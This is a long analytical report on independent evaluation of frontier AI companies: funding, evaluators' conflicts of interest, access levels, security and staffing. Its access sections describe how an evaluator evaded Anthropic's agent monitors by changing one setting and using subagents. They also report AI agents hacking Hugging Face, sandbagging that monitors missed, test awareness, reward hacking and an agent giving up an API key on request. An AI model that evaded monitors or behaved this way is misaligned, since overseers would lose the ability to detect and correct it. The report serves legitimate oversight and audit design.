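Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to embed evaluators, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Any payment model has to settle who provides the money and who picks the auditor, and the Gujarat reform changed both.

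The smallest change is for the company to pay the whole fee before the work starts. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required upfront payment. Paying upfront prevents a company from withholding money when it sees an unwelcome draft, but the company can still hire another auditor the next year. A multi-year contract that the company can't end in response to a finding would protect the auditor more.

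A pool comes closest to the Gujarat model. AI companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would set the fees and choose the auditors. No auditor would depend on the goodwill of a single company. The weakness is that if the companies appoint the body's board, the auditors will depend on the companies as a group.

Governments could pay instead, which would remove the commercial pressure but might bring political pressure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of both. Governments may also find it hard to keep the staff they need. In the interview that The Next Web summarises, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving said government AI institutes in the United States and Britain had struggled to retain staff.

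Donations let an evaluator start work without waiting for a law or for the companies to agree. They also let it study questions that no client would pay for. But a donor can stop giving at any time, and donors who own shares in AI companies bring back some of the conflict of interest that refusing the companies' money was supposed to remove.

The people who rely on an audit's results could also pay for it, as investors do for some credit ratings. Insurers would be a natural choice, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Investors are less reliable because those who already own shares in the company may prefer good news. Paying readers may also want to keep the report to themselves, in which case the public would not see it.

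If company money is the only option, whoever commissions the audit can still adapt measures used in Gujarat. The company's board or an outside body could choose the auditor, instead of the managers whose work is under review. The fee could be fixed in advance and set high enough for the auditor to do the work properly. Part of the budget could pay a second evaluator to re-check a sample of the results.

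### METR's money, its ties and its critics

METR avoids the problem of fees by refusing company money. It states in *Why donate?* that it also cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. Besides donations, METR has a small contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, an EU body.

METR's first large funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), donors gave about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, of which about $17 million was for METR. Its later supporters include Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street. Some of the money comes from pooled funds, which collect from many donors, so readers can't tell from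 a list of supporters how much of METR's money comes from people who own AI shares.

METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this undermines METR's refusal of cash, since tokens are the main product the companies sell. Gyges has a point, because without the free tokens METR would have to raise money to buy them or do less research. Tokens for testing a company's own model are easier to defend, since no evaluator can test a model without using it. METR could reduce doubts about its independence by publishing what each company's free tokens would have cost.

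Gyges wrote the essay in September, days after Anthropic's chief executive named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator. Its most serious charge is that METR is too close to Anthropic socially. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it was working from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

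The essay also names Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). METR's *Holden Karnofsky* confirms that he was an unpaid adviser, is married to Anthropic's president, and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. It also states that he is no longer affiliated with METR. The connection helps explain why outsiders see METR as part of Anthropic's circle, but on its own it is weak evidence about an assessment made after he left.

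*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, an Axios report (Curi, 2026), describes two newer ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. The second tie is an Anthropic employee who had just left to work at METR.

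If so, the board seat was not yet a conflict during the investigation, unless the couple already expected it. The reply does not cover what happened in November, when METR became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Christiano was on the foundation's board by then. METR could keep the investigator off its OpenAI work, or at least disclose the marriage in any report the investigator contributes to.

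METR's general policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes the test METR sets its staff. They must write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" who read it would trust the assessment materially less. The test is demanding, but METR's own staff apply it. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, so that someone outside the field would judge them.

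AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the AI research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. Barnes similarly argues that METR needs to hire people who might otherwise work for those companies, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. METR offers base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies, according to its *Careers* page. That should make a job offer from one of them less tempting, although base salaries don't include shares, which can be worth far more.

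A competent evaluator will have some ties to AI companies, but that does not excuse ties that are easy to avoid even in a small field. An evaluator can rent a separate office, take people off an audit while they are negotiating for a job with the company, and keep spouses of the company's directors away from the work. Former colleagues and old friends are harder to avoid, so readers need to know about them.

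Choosing an auditor from outside the field may only replace one conflict of interest with another. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that already evaluates AI for clients, but a contractor has an incentive to please the clients who pay it. Curi also mentions Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals would know what to look for, and they would have a strong incentive to find problems.

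METR's published review of the July risk report reached a less favourable conclusion than Anthropic did, which is some evidence that METR doesn't simply tell the company what it wants to hear. But no one can know whether an evaluator without METR's ties would have been harsher. Gyges also complains that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and both complaints would still apply if METR had no such ties.

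### Apollo Research, Goodfire and Accenture

Apollo Research sells Watcher, a product for monitoring AI agents. A separate team builds it, which makes evaluators less likely to shape a report to help sales, but both teams have the same owners, who profit if the product does well. A company that hires Apollo Research to evaluate it should disclose whether it also buys Watcher.

Goodfire's conflict of interest involves a competitor of the company it is assessing. According to Bak-Coleman, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, it partly owns a firm that is examining its main rival from inside. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. But OpenAI has reason to worry about its secrets, and readers could reasonably question whether a harsh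 report on OpenAI or a favorable one on Anthropic was impartial.

Accenture is further from the social circle that Gyges objects to, but it takes money from the company it evaluates. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI, so it benefits when customers trust the technology.

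Under Anthropic's definition, an independent evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. A consulting firm as large as Accenture could probably survive losing one client, but the loss may matter much more to the unit that does the evaluations and to the managers whose careers depend on that unit's growth.

The table puts the same questions to all four organisations.

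| Question | METR | Apollo Research | Goodfire | Accenture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is it? | Nonprofit | Public benefit corporation | Interpretability company | Consulting firm |
| Where does its money come from? | Donors and a small contract with the European AI Office | Investors and customers | Investors, including Anthropic in 2025 | Clients, including Anthropic for this work |
| What else links it to AI companies? | Free tokens; staff friendships; a spouse on the board of OpenAI's foundation | It sells Watcher in the field in which it evaluates | It assesses OpenAI, a rival of its investor | It helps customers adopt AI |
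| What kind of finding might suit it? | One that keeps its access, or one that worries its donors | One that shows a need for monitoring, or one that keeps a customer | One that favours Anthropic over OpenAI | One that keeps Anthropic as a client and reassures AI buyers |
| What should a commissioner ask first? | What are the tokens worth, and which donors hold AI shares? | Do the companies it evaluates buy Watcher, and do its investors own AI shares? | Does Anthropic still hold its stake, and with what rights? | How much other business does it do with Anthropic? |

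Of the four organisations, METR has the least direct financial reason to please a company. Its personal ties are the best documented, partly because it publishes them and partly because reporters and critics have looked for them. Another organisation may have a shorter list of known ties only because fewer people have checked.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions and the AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations that evaluate AI or work on related questions. On 18 September 2026 it published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR and Transluce, all signing in a personal capacity. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

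1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
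3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, subject to limited and temporary redactions.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such a conclusion.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

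The first condition allows a company to pay its evaluator as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The fourth partly makes up for this, because an evaluator with secure funding can afford to lose a client. The letter leaves open how much other business is "significant", which matters for a consulting firm, and whether a minority stake like Anthropic's in Goodfire counts as ownership.

The second condition also protects against personal ties, but only if the organisations are really separate. Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood Research's chief scientist when he investigated the Hugging Face hack alongside two METR researchers, and METR now lists him among its staff. Two evaluators with the same friends, donors and former colleagues may miss the same problems.

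The letter gives AEF-1, the forum's standard for outside evaluations, as an example of more detailed terms. METR helped to develop AEF-1 and used it for its *Frontier Risk Report*. The standard includes a checklist for evaluators to disclose their circumstances. It bars the company under evaluation from having financial or organisational control over the evaluator, and requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts, including shares held by the company's direct competitors.

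Bak-Coleman objects that the checklist's question about employment is too narrow. It covers only evaluators who work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation. An evaluator who left the company a month ago, or who is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no. METR gave that answer for its November assessment, although one evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman also points to a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The researcher is credited in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but does not appear in the report's checklist.

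The loophole is somewhat narrower than these examples suggest. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts would arguably cover a pending job offer, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures. But a general duty lets evaluators decide which conflicts are relevant, so a specific question would be harder to avoid. Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it can't prevent the hope of future access from influencing a current report.

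Medicine has worked on this problem longer, and some of its rules would be easy to borrow. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats an interest as relevant if it existed in the 48 months before an author submits a paper. A similar question in AEF-1 would have covered both of METR's cases. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. In such a small field, a long cooling-off period could exclude many of the people who know how a company works.

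The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology avoid this problem when they write treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to a relevant company, or to a maker of a competing product, may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations affected. An AI auditor could do the same. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI could explain to the audit team how the company trains its models, and colleagues without such ties would decide what the report concludes.

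## Agreeing what the auditor may see

Even a competent auditor with no conflicts of interest will miss a problem if the company doesn't give it access to the relevant evidence. Before the work starts, the company and the auditor have to agree which systems, records and people the auditor can reach. That agreement largely determines which safety claims the auditor can test.

An auditor's access can range from what the public product offers to what the company's own staff have. An access agreement should list each level separately, because a company can grant a higher level and withhold a lower one. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face hack, they worked in OpenAI's offices and read records of what its agents had done, but according to GovAI they could not query the model involved.

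### From the public product to versions without safeguards

An auditor can use the public product to test claims about what users will encounter, such as a claim that a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors must at least be able to query the system. Queries give concrete evidence about the system under audit, and the results match how it behaves in practice.

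Even a long run of harmless answers can't rule out rare failures. If an auditor sends 10,000 ordinary requests and sees no dangerous answer, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. (If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because a system with that rate would pass all *n* trials only about 5% of the time.) At that rate, a product that handles 100 million such requests a day would give about 30,000 dangerous answers. Attackers increase the risk because they search for the rare prompts that produce such answers.

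Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors shouldn't rely on queries alone. An AI system accepts so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses bias the result. A developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Through queries alone, auditors also can't separate the model from the filters around it, and when they ask a language model to explain a decision, its explanation often doesn't match its actual reasoning. Three of the 21 authors worked at Apollo Research, which stood to gain from deeper access, but that interest doesn't affect whether these points are correct.

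At the next level of access, an auditor receives the model before its release and can test a safety claim while the company still has time to act on the result. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further and shared their most capable internal models with METR, whether or not a release was near. With such a model, an auditor can check a company's claim about the upper limit of what its AI can do. But the company may change the model after the test, and its staff may already have been using it for months.

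Access to the chain of thought lets an auditor start to test claims about why a model behaved as it did. A model that fails a test on purpose can look like one that doesn't know the answer, and sometimes only its reasoning shows the difference. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that several evaluators of GPT-5 could read its chain of thought for this reason. GovAI cites a METR result in which monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read an agent's reasoning, and 52% when they could not.

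The chain of thought can still mislead an auditor. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when prompted, could deliberately underperform in ways that monitors designed to catch this missed. Training can also teach a model to write reasoning that scores well with the grader. Anthropic reported that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. An auditor who relies on the chain of thought therefore needs to know how the company trained the model.

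To check many claims about misuse, an auditor also needs a version of the model without its safeguards. If the protected version refuses every dangerous request, an auditor who tests only that version can't tell whether the model is able to answer. For GPT-5, OpenAI let outside testers in cybersecurity and biology use versions with and without safety measures. It also gave a panel of experts a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful, and asked them to score how much it would help a novice in biological scenarios they had devised.

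An auditor with both versions can separately test whether the model can give serious help with a weapon and whether the safeguards would block such help. Neither version shows what someone who stole the weights could do by training the model further.

### The model's internal workings

Casper and colleagues describe three things an auditor can do with full access to a model's weights and internal activity.

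An auditor with the weights can search for failures more efficiently. Software can use the weights to compute a gradient, which shows how a small change to the input would change the output, and follow it to inputs that make the model fail. Attackers without the weights have to search with less information or use attacks that others have developed. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an openly available model, then found that the attacks also worked on the closed models.

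Auditors can use fine-tuning to test a company's claim that a dangerous ability is gone. Developers often train a model to stop showing an ability, but the model can still have it. If a little fine-tuning brings the ability back, the company's training hid it without removing it. Experiments that Casper and colleagues cite found that training on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a language model's safety training.

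An auditor with internal access can also examine what the model represents internally. If the auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics, queries can only produce examples in which it did or didn't. With internal access, the auditor can train a simple program to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether a user has described themselves as liberal or conservative. If the program fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so can't easily adjust its answers to them. This is stronger evidence than a set of examples, although the program may fail only because it is too crude.

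*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more cautious about deep access. It points out that auditors can query any model, whatever its design, and that queries avoid some of the risks of stronger access. The two papers are compatible if the access an auditor gets depends on the claim being checked. An auditor checking whether a product refuses harmful requests may not need the weights, while one checking whether a model has really lost an ability probably does. Companies have an interest in how much access auditors get. Casper and colleagues note that in 2021 Google, while lobbying the European Union on its AI Act, argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code.

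Even a complete copy of the weights would not show an auditor how the company trained the model or how it uses the model. The auditor needs access to the code, data, documents and internal test results related to the model, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

### Training checkpoints and the case against testing only the last one

Drawing on earlier work by Casper and colleagues and by METR, Apollo Research gave three reasons in September 2026 why testing only the final checkpoint isn't enough:

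- Some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise during internal deployment, long before release. A misaligned model might start a rogue deployment inside the company or sabotage the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on the procedures, controls and norms around a model as much as on the model itself, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every deployment.
- A model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

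Evaluators need different kinds of access to address these problems. Earlier checkpoints let them find dangerous behaviour sooner, but don't show them whether the company's monitors work. An early checkpoint may also detect that it is being tested, as the final one does, so evaluators need evidence of how models behave in real use too.

Some experimental evidence supports examining several checkpoints. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader would prefer over what the user had asked for. An evaluator with only the final model would see the result of this shift, but not when it started or which part of the training caused it.

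An auditor who can see the training data and scoring rules can test a company's claims about what it rewarded. To check a claim that training never rewarded deception, for example, the auditor has to read the training tasks and their scoring rules. A common fault is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Auditors can also find problems in the data that nobody was looking for. Casper and colleagues describe audits of widely used training datasets that found child-abuse material others had overlooked.

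A large training run produces more checkpoints and transcripts than any auditor can study, so the agreement should let the auditor choose which ones to study. If the company chooses, a clean result covers only the parts of training that the company was willing to show.

### Records of internal use, and staff

Even an auditor who knew everything about a model couldn't confirm that its developer would notice if an AI agent misbehaved, because that depends on the company's computer systems.

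In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic used to monitor its internal agents, in what GovAI calls the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer. Changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from a different program, which greatly reduced the chance of it being monitored. The monitors also missed subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work). Simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors, even when they had been warned about the attack. METR called the problem with the setting "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

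Records also let an auditor check what a company's monitoring statistics leave out. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests during which its agents hacked Hugging Face. The small unmonitored share can contain the most dangerous activity, so an auditor needs to know which traffic it includes.

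Staff can explain what the records mean and describe what nobody wrote down, such as a rule that everyone ignores or a warning that a manager dismissed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". With access to staff, an auditor can test claims about how the company makes decisions. Employees can be mistaken or afraid of a manager, so the auditor should check what they say against documents. Even with all these levels of access, an auditor couldn't rule out a secret project that the company kept off the systems it showed.

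### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

The embedded placements of autumn 2026 were the first agreements to give outside evaluators the upper levels of access for more than a few weeks. They differ a great deal. The table draws on the parties' own announcements, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and the OpenAI terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

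| Agreement | People | Systems | Scope | Duration | Who sets the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR (October) | Six METR employees | Employee-like access to internal tools, on Anthropic's equipment and in its offices | Safety practices, incidents and alignment, under Amodei's pledge | Ongoing, under the same pledge | METR makes its own risk assessments within this broad brief |
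| OpenAI and Apollo Research (November) | Six evaluators | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased; training data; test results; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged; pre-approved employees | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Four months | The agreement names four claims to check |
| OpenAI and METR (November) | METR staff | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A first phase on this run, with preliminary agreement on a later test of monitors | The agreement fixes the run; METR sets priorities within it |
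| OpenAI and Transluce (November) | Transluce staff whom OpenAI approves | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought; selected internal tests; many transcripts; safety documents | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December | The agreement fixes the topic; OpenAI decides whether to grant more access |
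| OpenAI and Goodfire (November) | Interpretability researchers | Model internals, which they study with Goodfire's own platform | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | A continuing collaboration, with findings along the way | The work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and to change the scope when something unexpected turns up. METR's brief at Anthropic comes closest to this. At OpenAI, METR can follow its own leads, but only within one training run. If it finds a sign that a problem began in an earlier run, it will need OpenAI's permission to examine that run.

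Apollo Research's four claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claim about internal use will be the hardest to check. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. If Apollo Research later saw only flagged behaviour, it could easily miss whatever the monitors had missed. To check the claim properly, it would need a sample of activity that no monitor flagged.

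Goodfire's work differs from the rest because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less assurance than an assessment designed to check OpenAI's claims.

Auditors also need the skills to use deep access. Commenting on METR's placement at Anthropic, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.

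### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

Critics say that the November agreements fall well short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised on 12 September. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

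Transluce, one of the participants, agrees with the critics about the label, writing that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but thought the company seemed to be retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI had presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and did not mention the pledge.

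OpenAI describes the programme as a beginning. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most to important and timely safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list, and can seek official statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to aim for a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access.

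The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but there were no standards when Altman made the pledge either. An ordinary employee can message a colleague on another team without first asking an executive. Given what OpenAI has offered so far, the critics are right that it has not kept the pledge.

Whether the narrower access is enough depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Transluce can probably learn a lot about the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests in six weeks without reading Slack, but it can't discover a serious problem in a part of the company it never looks at. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also set out in advance what it wanted outsiders to examine, publishing four areas and seven principles for assessors ten days after Altman's pledge. A company can reasonably suggest priorities, but if its suggestions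 become the limits of the audit, evaluators will mostly examine risks that the company already knows about.

### Trade secrets, customer data and leaks

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. An evaluator who works on site can pick up unwritten knowledge, such as how engineers fix a training problem, and may overhear conversations unrelated to the audit. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each has to trust it with secrets that would interest the other.

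Customer data raises a separate problem, because customers never agreed to let an auditor read their conversations. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions make an exception for such data, and auditors can answer most questions about internal agents without it. An auditor who checks how a company detects misuse may need some, but could read it inside the company and take away only screened results, as researchers do with sensitive health data.

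Audits also carry a legal risk, because a court can order a company to hand over what an outside investigator wrote. GovAI gives the example of the American bank Capital One, which had to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. While audits remain voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny takes on a risk that more secretive rivals avoid.

Companies also worry that attackers will reach their secrets through the auditor. METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August that it had suffered two security incidents earlier in the year, which it called near-misses.

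*Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how, in March, attackers stole a key that let METR use publicly available models. A METR researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer, behind a login page. The researcher had used AI to write the control software, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login check, leaving the agents open to anyone on the internet for several days. An attacker found the page and got the key by asking an agent for it.

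The attacker then used the key for three weeks. METR's experiments normally use so much computing power that nobody noticed at first, and METR had set no spending limit. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but the model's provider was giving METR free access.

The incident in May came closer to exposing a secret. Attackers were using AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems and trying to trick staff into giving up passwords. They probably wanted access to frontier models for financial gain. At around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to search the database behind its public website of agent transcripts. A bug could have let someone read unpublished results, and the database contained sensitive model data that should not have been there. An independent security researcher found and reported the problem. The attackers had tried the same entry point in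 passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private.

METR and its security consultants believe that neither incident exposed sensitive information. METR has since tightened its rules about keeping credentials on outside machines, improved its monitoring and added spending alerts. Still, before companies send an evaluator an unreleased model, they have good reason to ask how it protects its systems.

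### On-site work and need-to-know rules

If evaluators work in the company's offices and on its computers, the most sensitive material never has to leave. METR mistakenly put sensitive model data in its own public-facing database, which could not have happened if the data had stayed on a company's machines. With remote testing, the company has to send model credentials over the internet, and anyone who breaks into the evaluator's network may be able to use them.

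Other industries already give outsiders controlled access to sensitive systems and sites. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank gives inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts may examine a rival's source code on a secured computer but can't take copies. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.

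Need-to-know rules, which security engineers call least privilege, limit the damage if one person makes a mistake or one account is compromised. Each evaluator gets only the access their task requires, and the company logs how they use it and can withdraw it quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

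The company can also let evaluators analyse a model's internals without letting them copy its weights. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access. In one version, evaluators develop a test on a mock model and the company then runs it on the real one. Such access is difficult to secure because certain outputs could let someone reconstruct the weights.

None of this stops an evaluator from remembering what they learned. Companies can require evaluators to wait before joining a competitor. American law has a similar rule for some senior bank examiners, who must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers, so an evaluator bound by such a rule may be less likely than an employee to carry secrets to a rival.

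These precautions can hinder the audit. A company that logs every file an evaluator opens can work out what the evaluator suspects. An agreement could reduce this problem by letting only the company's security staff see the logs, and only to investigate a suspected leak. Physical separation from other teams prevents accidental leaks, but it also prevents chance conversations that might reveal a problem. Need-to-know rules require someone to predict what an evaluator will need, which is often impossible in an open-ended investigation.

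The most important thing to agree is who decides what the evaluator needs. GovAI recommends that companies grant every request for further information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell the evaluator the reason. OpenAI decides which of Transluce's requests to approve, but Transluce will publish its requests, OpenAI's decisions, and how these affected its conclusions. Someone commissioning an audit can ask for both terms, since neither requires the company to reveal what it wants to keep secret.

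## Finding enough people, time and computing power

Good access achieves little if evaluators don't have time to use it. Apollo Research warned in September 2026 that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators get too few resources. METR had only 35 staff that August, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's visit to METR's office. A recruitment site's *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026* lists roughly 4,000 employees at OpenAI. That is more than 100 for each person at METR, which also assesses Anthropic, Google and Meta.

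### Staff and pay

An audit team can be much smaller than the company, but it needs a similar range of skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that nobody can audit a development role that has no counterpart on the audit team. By this standard, a team of machine-learning researchers might understand a model's training very well but be unable to judge how well the company guards the weights.

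METR's first postings at AI companies were small. In March, one employee spent three weeks alone testing Anthropic's monitoring, which resulted in a 26-page report for the company, according to METR (2026). METR's *Updates* describes a similar three-week test at OpenAI, conducted by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research and published in October. The team that entered Anthropic that month has six people, more than a sixth of METR's staff.

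This work competes with METR's older work testing individual models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports on models in 2025 and only two in 2026. In 2026 METR also published the *Frontier Risk Report* and four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and helped investigate the Hugging Face hack.

Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI is its only embedded posting so far. The company's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives no total headcount or budget, but it shows that only some of the staff are evaluators, while others build monitoring products or work on policy. The San Francisco office had three people in May, and the company hoped to have more than ten there by the end of the year. Even within the scheming team, evaluations had become the second priority, after basic research into how scheming might arise in future models.

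METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits "strong interest from candidates" for its hires that spring, some of whom came from top PhD programmes. Yet Barnes told Business Insider in August that METR would ideally be many times larger and that the supply of talent was holding it back.

MATS Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the field lacks senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Organisations therefore hire very selectively, and promising candidates can't get in. Auditing probably suffers from this more than most research does, because although a junior evaluator can run an existing test, it takes experience to notice that an engineer's explanation doesn't fit the logs.

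Pay is part of the problem, though METR's salaries are high. Its job advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000 a year, but no shares. METR can't offer shares in the companies it assesses, because they would give its staff a reason to want favorable findings. Apollo Research and Goodfire can offer shares in themselves, but then their evaluators gain if the business grows, which may depend on keeping AI companies happy.

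A company can also try to buy an entire evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. If Goodfire had accepted, its interpretability researchers would have joined OpenAI, and the public would have lost an outside assessor.

### Time before release

In April 2025, METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stressed that outside testers had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. The two accounts are compatible, because a tester can receive several versions of a model and still lack time to study any of them properly.

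Some testing windows in 2026 were very short. *A Science of Scheming* reports that Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could see the chain of thought on only two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples it mentioned that it might be in a test. Given this and the short window, Apollo Research concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

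More computing power would not have solved this. It lets an evaluator run a test more times in three days, but someone still has to read the transcripts, work out what made the model suspicious and build a more convincing test. OpenAI could have helped by sharing checkpoints earlier, while it was still training the model.

Embedded postings last longer, from three weeks for the monitoring tests to four months for Apollo Research's pilot, but companies keep releasing models in the meantime. Apollo Research lists assessments of five OpenAI models between 5 February and 3 September 2026, an average of one every seven and a half weeks. At that pace, OpenAI would release about two more models during a four-month posting. Whoever commissions an audit should therefore agree a minimum testing period for each important release, even if an evaluator is already inside the company.

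### Computing power and money

Evaluators may have to run a model thousands of times, and they get much of the computing power from the companies they assess. In the pilot, OpenAI is supplying the computing power Apollo Research needs for its own tests.

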